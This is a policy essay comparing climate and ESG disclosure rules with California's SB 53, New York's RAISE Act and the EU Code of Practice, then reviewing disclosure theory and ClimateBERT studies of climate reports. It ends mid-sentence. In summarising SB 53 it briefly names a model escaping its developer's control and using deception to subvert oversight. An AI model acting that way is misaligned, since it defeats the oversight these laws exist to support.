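# Climate and ESG disclosure rules as a guide to laws on published AI safety frameworks

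## What the climate rules and the AI framework laws require companies to publish

Climate and sustainability disclosure rules require companies to publish information about their environmental and social record, and about the risks that climate change poses to them. People in finance usually call this ESG (environmental, social and governance) reporting. Companies did most of it voluntarily until the late 2010s, when the European Union began to require it of large firms. California and New York have since applied the same approach to artificial intelligence. Their laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish an AI safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The EU has a similar arrangement, but developers there send most of the documents to a regulator.

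The AI laws are very new, and California's has applied only since January 2026. Researchers have studied climate reporting for much longer, and their work bears on whether compulsory publication changes what companies do or mainly what they write. That question matters just as much for AI, but how much of the research applies there depends partly on how similar the two sets of requirements are.

A disclosure rule makes a company publish information, while a conduct rule governs how the company acts. A cap on emissions is a conduct rule. A duty to report emissions is a disclosure rule, and a company that truthfully reports a doubling of its emissions has complied with it. Two California AI bills show the difference. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to build in a full shutdown capability, have safety protocols ready before training began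 and undergo a yearly outside audit. SB 53, which passed a year later, contains none of these requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch", with transparency as its means of ensuring safety.

Disclosure rules can cover a company's processes and its outcomes. Process disclosure describes policies, oversight and risk management, such as which committee reviews climate risk, how often it meets and who reports to it. Outcome figures are measured results, such as tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted or injuries at work. Readers can compare outcome figures between companies and across years if everyone measures them the same way. Process disclosure is harder to compare and harder to challenge, since a company can truthfully describe an impressive committee that achieves very little.

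### The TCFD template

The usual template for climate-risk reports came from a private-sector group, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set it up in December 2015 with Michael Bloomberg as chair. The TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) were voluntary, and their intended readers were investors, lenders and insurance underwriters. The TCFD sorted eleven recommended disclosures under four headings:

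- Governance: how the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities, and what part management plays in assessing and managing them.
- Strategy: which risks and opportunities the company sees over the short, medium and long term; how they affect its business and financial planning; and how well its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less.
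- Risk management: how the company identifies and assesses climate risks, how it manages them, and how this work fits into its wider risk management.
- Metrics and targets: which metrics the company uses; its Scope 1, Scope 2 and, "if appropriate", Scope 3 emissions; and its targets, with its performance against them.

The three scopes come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard. Scope 1 emissions come from sources a company owns or controls. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 emissions come from its suppliers and customers, and are usually the largest part and the hardest to measure. Companies convert each gas into its carbon dioxide equivalent, so that a steelmaker and a supermarket can report in the same unit.

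Nine of the eleven recommendations begin with the word "describe". Only the emissions recommendation covers a quantity that every company would calculate by roughly the same method.

That item was also easier to avoid than the descriptions because of materiality, the test of whether information matters enough for a company to report it. In finance, information is usually material if a reasonable investor would think it important when buying or selling. The TCFD's *Recommendations* places governance and risk management disclosures in the annual financial filing in every case, but includes those on strategy and on metrics and targets only when the company judges them material. The Task Force did suggest that companies with over $1 billion in revenue in high-emitting industries such as energy, transport, construction materials and agriculture consider publishing the information elsewhere if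 they left it out of their filings. By its count, about 2,250 of roughly 15,000 companies fit this description, and they produced over 90% of the Scope 1 and 2 emissions in those industries.

A company that followed the 2017 recommendations and decided that climate was not material was still expected to describe its processes, but not to publish a figure. In new guidance in 2021, the Task Force asked all organisations to disclose Scope 1 and 2 emissions regardless of materiality. It never required assurance, meaning an outside professional's opinion on the report, but it did ask for internal review similar to that for financial reporting, probably by the chief financial officer and the audit committee. The Task Force disbanded in October 2023, and the Financial Stability Board passed the job of monitoring climate disclosures to the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting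 standards.

### The European directives and the American rule

The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) dates from 2014, before the TCFD existed, and companies first reported under it on the 2017 financial year. It covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, about 11,700 companies and groups. They had to report on the environment, their workforce, human rights and corruption. For each subject, they described their policies, the results of those policies, the main risks and how they managed them, and gave the performance indicators relevant to their business. A company with no policy on a subject could explain why it had none.

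The NFRD let companies choose their own indicators and reporting standard, so it produced few figures that readers could compare across companies. Its materiality test was broader than the TCFD's, because companies had to report what readers needed to understand the impact of their activity as well as their performance and position. The European Commission later called this double materiality, because it covers effects on the world as well as effects on the company. For assurance, auditors only had to confirm that the company had produced a statement, although member states could require a check of the contents, and France, Italy and Spain did.

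In 2022 the EU replaced the NFRD with the far more ambitious Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). It was meant to cover all large companies and most listed smaller ones, around 50,000 by the Commission's estimate. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the Commission adopted in 2023, contain the detailed requirements. There are two general standards and ten on particular topics. The climate standard calls for gross Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, energy use, targets and any plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy. The standard on a company's own workforce calls for many disclosures, including the number and rate of accidents at work.

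How much of this a company publishes depends on its double materiality assessment. Every company in scope must make general disclosures on governance, strategy and the assessment itself. The topic standards apply only where the company finds the topic material, and a company that finds climate immaterial has to explain its reasoning in detail. The TCFD's 2017 recommendations likewise asked every company to describe its process but made the figures depend on the company's own judgement. Under the CSRD, however, an outside assurer checks that judgement. The directive requires limited assurance, a fairly light review in which the assurer reports whether anything suggests the report is wrong. The EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance, which is close to a financial audit, and has narrowed the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

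In the United States the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, adopted a climate rule on March 6, 2024 by three votes to two. The rule never took effect. One of the handier summaries of it is in the document with which the agency proposed to withdraw it, the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Almost every company registered with the SEC would have had to disclose:

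- climate risks that had materially affected it or were reasonably likely to
- any oversight of climate risk by its board, material or not, and management's role in handling the material risks
- any process it had for identifying, assessing and managing material climate risks
- any climate target with a material effect on its business, and the money spent on reaching it
- the costs of severe weather in its financial statements, above a threshold of 1%

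The duty to report emissions was narrower. It would have applied only to larger listed companies (those with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, with exemptions for some smaller and newer firms), and only to Scope 1 and 2 emissions that were material to investors. The SEC did not adopt double materiality. Companies that reported emissions would have needed limited assurance on them from the third year after their reporting began, and the largest would have moved to reasonable assurance some years later.

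### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. Most of its duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A company's duties depend on two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

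SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The Act covers only the outward half of what climate reporting calls double materiality, a company's effects on the world. The TCFD and the SEC dealt mainly with the other half, the risk to the company and its investors.

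A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten things:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice.
2. Setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them.
3. Applying mitigations in light of those tests.
4. Reviewing the tests and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.
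5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance so that all of this happens.
10. Managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

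None of the ten items sets a level that the developer must meet. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, and decides which mitigations are enough. But the same sentence of the Act requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and failure to comply with it is a violation in its own right. SB 53 therefore combines a rule on disclosing process with a rule on conduct that the developer writes. The climate rules have no such rule on conduct. A company that misses its published climate target must report the miss if the target is material, but the miss does not breach the reporting rule.

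The developer can also rewrite its framework. It must review the document at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, but the 30-day rule makes it illegal to make material ones without telling the public, which is somewhat useful to anyone who reads these documents closely.

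A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers already tend to release with a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

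Other information goes only to the state. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception, outside a test, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

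The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers must also publish model reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The Act does not require assurance. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties and how far they were involved, but it appears that it can lawfully report that it used none.

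### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in autumn 2025 included a rule on conduct, barring developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

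The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, ten framework topics and 30-day rule as SB 53, but differs from it in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its running costs. The department can write further regulations under the Act. California's legislature did not give its own agencies that general power, so New York is more likely to ask for something more specific eventually.

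As in California, developers must publish their frameworks and model reports on their websites and send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to the state in confidence. The first anonymised annual report is due in 2028.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois also has a transparency law, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws.

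The European counterpart is the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has systemic risk. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the rules against these providers, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

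Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as in California, but the Code sets more rules for how companies act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and commit not to go ahead with a model that fails them. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They send the full framework and model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but publish only summaries, and only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

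### Where the requirements match

SB 53's list of topics overlaps heavily with the TCFD's on governance and risk management and less on strategy, and it has almost no equivalent of the TCFD's emissions figure. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act standardises only the list of topics. A large developer must publish a summary of its test results, the Act's closest equivalent to an outcome figure, but the Act doesn't specify a test, unit or scale. Two developers could each report that a new model stayed below the threshold for help with biological weapons after using different tests and setting different thresholds. Incident counts might have served as a rough equivalent of workplace injury figures, but California will publish them without naming the companies.

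By this comparison, research on narrative climate reporting is a closer guide to SB 53 than research on compulsory emissions figures. The numbers in the last column refer to the ten framework topics above.

| TCFD heading | What the TCFD recommends | Nearest requirement in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight; management's role | Internal governance practices (9), with no mention of the board |
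| Strategy | Risks over the short, medium and long term; effects on business and planning; resilience in different scenarios | Review of tests and mitigations in decisions to deploy or use a model (4); nothing on scenarios |
| Risk management | Processes for identifying, assessing and managing risk; fit with wider risk management | Testing against thresholds (2), mitigations (3), security of weights (7), incident response (8), internal use (10) |
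| Metrics and targets: the company's own | Metrics in use; targets and performance against them | Thresholds of the developer's choosing (2); summary of test results in each model report |
| Metrics and targets: emissions | Scope 1, Scope 2 and, if appropriate, Scope 3, in a common unit | None |
| No counterpart in the TCFD | | Use of outside standards (1), third-party assessment (5), rules for updating (6), duty to comply with the framework |

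## Why publication might change conduct, and why it might only change words

A disclosure rule leaves a company free to act as it did before, so any change in its conduct must come indirectly. Accounting researchers call such a change a real effect, to distinguish it from a change in what the company reports. Several theories explain how real effects could arise, and several others explain why a company might only get better at writing. Their predictions differ, so evidence can distinguish at least some of them.

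### Pressure from readers

The usual account runs through the people who read the information. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and described how they work as an "action cycle":

1. The law makes a company publish something.
2. Readers obtain the information and understand it.
3. They act differently because of it, for instance by shopping elsewhere, selling shares or organising a protest.
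4. The company notices, works out why, and changes its products or practices.

Hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles County are an example of publication changing both customers' choices and businesses' conduct. Each restaurant posts an A, B or C at its entrance, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. Restaurants with a C lost revenue, and research suggests that kitchens became cleaner and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness.

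Few policies work this well. Of eight American policies that Fung and colleagues compared, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting had become firmly part of how both readers and companies made decisions. The cycle can fail at any step. Employers have to post safety sheets about hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the contents, and a worker who understands the sheet may still have no better job to go to. Large employers have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure, which workers understand, but the notice comes after the employer has decided to close the plant.

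Disclosure can sometimes change conduct even when only specialists read it. American banks have to publish data on their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood, which hardly any borrower looks at. Community groups used the data to document discrimination, and banks took the findings seriously when they wanted to merge and had to show that they met community lending requirements. AI safety frameworks will probably depend on specialist readers too, since very few chatbot users will ever read a framework.

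Even when readers and companies both respond to disclosure, the result may not be what the legislature wanted. A shopper who reads a nutrition label might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. Some factories that had to report toxic pollution made "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated it. Journalists ranked factories by the pounds of chemicals they released, which encouraged companies to reduce the total weight even where toxicity or exposure mattered more.

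Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) identifies this faith in readers as the theory behind SB 53, and rejects it because financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. This test seems too demanding, because a label can improve some diets without ending obesity. A better reason for caution is that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer, as Graham (2023) argues in *Disclosure Dilemmas*. America's financial reporting laws of the 1930s at first lacked standardised reports and left out banks and railroads.

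### Attention inside the company

Having to report might also change a company that nobody outside is watching. According to Fung and colleagues, some chief executives said they first focused on their companies' total toxic pollution when legislation made them sign the reports. Managers who already want a safer or cleaner company can also use a reporting duty to argue for it.

This internal route is easiest to picture when a company must report an outcome, such as tonnes emitted, because somebody has to add up the total. It could also work for process disclosure. An employee who has to describe how the company responds to incidents may discover that nobody has decided who is in charge of them. But the evidence from the pollution reports is limited to what some executives said about themselves, and executives have reason to describe themselves as attentive.

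### Why good companies might reveal themselves

Economists have argued that companies will disclose their quality truthfully even when no law requires it (Grossman, 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom, 1981, *Good News and Bad News*). The argument assumes that each company knows its own quality, that outsiders know it does, and that a company may stay silent but cannot lie, because outsiders can check its claims.

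Suppose three companies have safety records worth 90, 60 and 30 points, and investors will pay $1 million for each point they expect.

- If all three stay silent, investors expect the average, 60, and value each company at $60 million. The best company can do better by publishing its score, so it does, and its value rises to $90 million.
- Investors now know that a silent company has either 60 or 30, so they expect 45. The middle company publishes and gets $60 million instead of $45 million.
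- Only the worst company is left. Investors know that its score is 30 whether it publishes or not.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman illustrates it with a seller who labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Buyers assume that anything the seller leaves out is bad, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

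If the assumptions held, there would be little need to require publication beyond a law against lying. One weak assumption is that outsiders know how much the company knows. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. A duty to measure and report would remove that option.

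The argument can fail, too, when a disclosure is too long for its reader to absorb. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available data, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports just the most favourable items. The buyer expects this and discounts the report accordingly, so isn't fooled, but still learns less than the seller knows.

### What happens when nobody can check

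Now suppose that investors cannot check the claims. The companies with scores of 30 and 60 can both claim 90 at no cost, and the best company truthfully claims 90. Investors see three identical claims, learn nothing from them and value each company at the average, $60 million. Such claims are cheap talk, meaning that they cost little to make and readers cannot easily check them.

Cheap talk also weakens the reason to improve. If the middle company spent money to raise its real score from 60 to 90, the average would rise only from 60 to 70. The company would gain $10 million for an improvement worth $30 million. In a market with hundreds of companies, it would gain almost nothing.

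Whether a claim is cheap talk depends on how specific it is. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Process disclosures contain both kinds of claim. An outsider with some access could check whether a safety committee met four times last year, but would struggle to check whether the company has a "strong safety culture".

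Punishment can partly make up for the difficulty of checking. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that someone detects and punishes an overclaim, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from overclaiming. If investors believed its claim of 90, the worst company in the example would gain 60 points, or $60 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to keep it honest.

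SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At the same 10% chance, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, so the fine alone would deter only overclaims that gain the developer less than that. Certain detection would raise that limit to $1 million, which is under 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face the penalty. Stanford Law School makes a similar point about the size of the fine and adds that the Attorney General, the law's only enforcer, has many other priorities, which suggests that *p* may be low as well.

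*F* includes more than the fine, however. A developer might also lose customers and staff or provoke a stricter law, and the resulting losses could easily exceed the fine. A developer may also commit several violations at once. But the penalty for false statements applies only to claims specific enough to be false, so a developer can lower its risk by being vague.

### Greenwashing under threat of punishment

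Greenwashing means making a company's environmental conduct look better than it is through false, vague or selective statements. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, focus on selective statements, which are all true. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Researchers writing for LSE (2016) measured selective disclosure by looking for companies that published many minor environmental indicators and left out the important ones. They found that scrutiny from civil society was a key influence on how much companies did this.

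Lyon and Maxwell built a model of how a company responds to such scrutiny. The company has two activities, and each succeeds with probability *r*, which everyone knows. Before reporting, the manager learns the result of each activity with probability *θ*. The manager can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If the company announces a success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist exposes it with probability *α* and imposes a penalty *P*, for example through a boycott. When a success is worth *u* and a failure *d*, the company no longer gains by hiding the failure once the expected penalty *αP* reaches *u* − *d*. This is the deterrence condition again, with the gain at its largest possible value.

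The penalty matters only when the manager knows of one success and one failure. The manager can then report both, report only the success (which is greenwashing) or say nothing. A company with a poor reputation gains a lot from announcing a success and loses little by admitting a failure that everyone expected, so it reports both. A company with a good reputation gains little from the success and could lose a lot from the failure, so it says nothing. When penalties are low, the companies with reputations in between greenwash.

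Once penalties are high enough to stop greenwashing, every company with mixed results reports either both its successes and its failures or neither. Companies with *r* above 1/(2 − *θ*) report neither. Suppose a company's activities succeed 80% of the time, and each success is worth $100 million and each failure nothing. If the company reports one success and one failure, it is valued at $100 million.

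- If its manager learns each result only half the time, the dividing line is at 67% and the company stays silent. Investors can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or has no news, and they value it at about $127 million.
- If its manager learns each result 90% of the time, the dividing line moves up to 91%. Silence now looks like concealment and would bring the value down to about $57 million, so the company reports both results.

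Harsher punishment therefore reduces greenwashing, but it makes some good companies with poor internal information say less, which is one possible reason some companies have gone quiet about their climate goals. Harsher punishment also makes bad companies with good information say more. As support, Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, after which major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. That fits the model, but a page count can't show whether the companies were admitting failures or advertising successes.

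A company in this model has no reason of its own to improve the manager's information, because ignorance makes silence more believable. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may have to encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which include a way of measuring environmental impacts. SB 53 moves in this direction by requiring large developers to describe their testing. But the law also binds them to what they publish, so a cautious developer could replace a precise promise with a vague one, which would be a milder form of silence.

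### Decoupling

These models treat a company as a single person who knows some facts and decides what to say. Sociologists explain the gap between words and conduct differently. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations have many formal structures because society expects them to. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy and resources and makes an organisation more likely to survive, whether or not they help with its work. Sometimes they get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the two apart and avoids looking closely at how well they match. The lasting gap between the formal policies an organisation displays and its daily practice is called decoupling. A board's climate committee would be decoupled if the people who approve new power plants never had to consult it.

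A gap between what a company says and what it does can arise without anyone intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure developed such gaps in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. This matters for the deterrence condition because a larger fine won't do much about a gap that senior managers don't know exists.

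Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, observe that organisations face growing pressure to bring their practices into line with their policies. Besides the gap between policy and practice, they describe a second form of decoupling, between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out a policy that does little for its stated purpose. Staff can spend a lot of time on such a policy, and outsiders who check for compliance will find plenty of evidence of it.

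Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it skips the test before a rushed launch, its practice doesn't match its policy, and it would violate SB 53. If it runs the test every time but the test is a poor measure of the danger, its practice matches its policy but doesn't serve the policy's purpose. The developer could still be in full compliance with SB 53.

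### What each account predicts

Some of the predictions below come directly from the works above, and others are reasonable extensions of them.

| Account | Published text | Measured outcomes | Practice inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from readers | More usable detail on whatever readers act on | Improve most where readers understand the information and can hurt the company | Managers follow readers' reactions and respond to them |
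| Internal attention | May change little | Improve even at companies with few outside readers, mostly where nobody had measured the problem before | Senior managers see new information and act on it |
| Unravelling | Good performers publish first, then the rest | Match the published claims; improve if outsiders reward quality | Companies pay for measurements that outsiders can check |
| Cheap talk | Good and bad performers make much the same claims | Bear little relation to the claims and do not improve | Little changes outside the reporting team |
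| Selective disclosure under threat | Less one-sided; some companies say more and others less | No change, because the model takes performance as given | Some companies avoid learning about their own failures |
| Decoupling of policy from practice | Formal policies spread and come to look alike | Little change | Staff ignore the policies or work around them |
| Decoupling of means from ends | Detailed policies, with evidence of compliance | Little change | Staff follow the policies, at some cost in time and money |

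Longer and more detailed reports would fit most of these accounts, so the text alone reveals little about which is right. Comparing the text with outcomes is more informative, provided that someone other than the company can check the outcomes. Otherwise, a reduction that exists only on paper looks the same as a real one. If the reports improve and the outcomes do not, cheap talk and both forms of decoupling remain possible. Finding out whether anyone follows the policies then requires evidence from inside the company, such as records or interviews with staff.

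Pressure from readers and internal attention should both improve outcomes, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Timing helps a little, because internal attention should begin when employees start to compile the report, while readers can respond only after publication. But a company that expects criticism may act before it publishes. A better test is probably to look at a company that has to report but that almost nobody outside reads about. If its conduct improves as much as a famous competitor's, pressure from readers is unlikely to be the main reason.

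## Text studies of climate reports

Researchers study how climate reporting has changed by training language models to label passages in annual reports and then counting the labels, since there are thousands of reports and nobody can read them all closely. Much of this work concerns the TCFD. Companies could publicly declare their support for its recommendations, and researchers could then study what those companies wrote.

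### Reports before and after the TCFD

Bingler and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, asked whether TCFD supporters disclosed more about climate risk after the recommendations came out in 2017. They trained BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, to pick out text on climate risk and sort it under the TCFD's four headings, and called the result ClimateBERT.

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold described the training in a blog post about an early version of the study. The model learned from more than 17,000 labelled sentences on climate risk, all from company reports, and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey of research on automated detection, that the labels came from the headings in the reports. In practice, ClimateBERT therefore classifies text as governance if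 it resembles what companies put under governance headings.

The early version covered annual reports from more than 800 supporters over six years, including some from before 2017 as a baseline. The published version used a smaller sample of 301 companies from 2014 to 2019, according to Hejrani in *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework*. Both versions found little change. In the early one, the share of annual reporting on TCFD topics rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote particularly little about strategy or about metrics and targets.

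Bingler and colleagues concluded that support for the TCFD was "mostly cheap talk". The increase in disclosure was so small that companies might only have rearranged information they already published. Companies had also added the most information under the headings least useful to investors. For example, a description of the risk committee doesn't help investors estimate what a carbon tax would cost the company.

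The charge of cherry-picking seems a bit harsh, because the 2017 recommendations applied the materiality test only to strategy and metrics, and a company that followed them fully could produce this pattern. The study also looked only at TCFD supporters. If other companies' climate reporting was shrinking at the time, even a two-point rise could be a real effect of the TCFD, but if it was growing just as fast, the TCFD may have had no effect.

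Bingler and colleagues thought compulsory reporting might work better, and pointed to France, which has required detailed climate-risk reports from large financial institutions since 2016. French disclosures were much fuller by 2020, especially on strategy and metrics. That is encouraging, but one country is weak evidence because French companies may differ from others in many ways besides being subject to this law.

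### The cheap talk index

A company can write a lot about climate without promising anything specific. For their next study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues therefore measured how specific the climate statements were in 14,618 annual reports for 2010 to 2020. The reports came from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers about 1,500 large listed companies in developed countries.

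They used a newer model, also called ClimateBERT. Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateBert*, had given a general language model extra practice at guessing hidden words in just over 2 million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. The 2024 study then trained versions of this model to answer three questions about a paragraph:

1. Is it about climate?
2. Does it contain a commitment or an action, meaning a target for the future or something the company has already done?
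3. Is it specific, with clear and tangible details about this particular company?

The cheap talk index is the share of commitments and actions that are not specific:

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments and actions ÷ all commitments and actions

Suppose a report has 50 paragraphs on climate, and 20 of them contain a commitment or an action. Twelve of the 20 are specific, such as a plan to replace the boilers at a named factory by 2027. The other eight only express dedication to a low-carbon future. The index is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40. If next year's report repeats all 20 paragraphs and adds five more vague ones, the index rises to 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52, although the specific commitments haven't changed. A rise in the index can therefore come from more vague paragraphs, fewer specific ones, or both.

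In a working version of the study with slightly fewer reports, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues found that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk increased by almost 80%. Financial companies' commitments grew by more than 150% and their cheap talk by more than 60%. Energy companies made fewer commitments over the decade but used more cheap talk, according to Altiorem's summary of the study.

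The study then tested whether three voluntary initiatives went with more specific text. Besides the TCFD, these were Climate Action 100+, a group of investors who jointly press selected companies on climate, and the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' emissions targets. Bingler and colleagues gave the detailed results in slides on the working version:

- TCFD supporters scored 0.035 to 0.039 higher on the index than comparable companies. From 2017 onwards the gap was 0.021 to 0.025, and it was statistically weak or insignificant.
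- Companies that Climate Action 100+ had targeted scored 0.036 to 0.063 lower. This result held up from 2017 onwards.
- Companies with a science-based target showed no clear difference.

The published abstract reports the TCFD result only as an association, which is safer than the causal claim in the blog post on this version. The regressions compare companies in the same sector and year, adjusting for country. They do not compare a company with its own earlier reports, so they can't show whether supporters became vaguer after signing up or had been vague all along.

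The Climate Action 100+ result is more interesting because investors picked the companies, which could not volunteer. It fits the idea that pressure from powerful readers improves the text, but companies that attract such attention may also have more concrete climate projects to describe.

Bingler and colleagues also linked cheap talk to emissions, which is the finding that makes the index look most useful, but the evidence is patchy. Their slides show no significant relationship between the index and emissions growth over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk had faster growth in total emissions, but for Scope 1 and 2 alone, the link was significant in only one of the two regressions. The link was therefore strongest when the total included Scope 3 emissions, which are hard to measure. These results don't show whether a reporting rule reduces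 emissions. Testing that requires comparing companies under the rule with companies outside it.

Companies with more serious or widely reported environmental controversies had vaguer reports, and companies with vaguer reports had slightly more controversy a year later. Companies may turn to vague, positive language when they are in trouble, as suggested in the paper, but bad management might well cause both the controversies and the vagueness.

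### American companies with a comparison group

Hejrani, a researcher at the University of Auckland, added the comparison group that the 2022 study lacked. The study used about 45,800 annual filings by American companies for 2011 to 2022. Its method, difference-in-differences, compared the change among TCFD supporters after 2017 with the change among non-supporters. Hejrani sorted the text with ClimateBERT models and counted the words under each heading.

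Supporters increased their climate text by more than non-supporters did, by an amount equal to about 9% of the average filing's climate text. The estimate falls to between 6% and 7% when the analysis compares each company with itself over time. The breakdown by heading is more informative:

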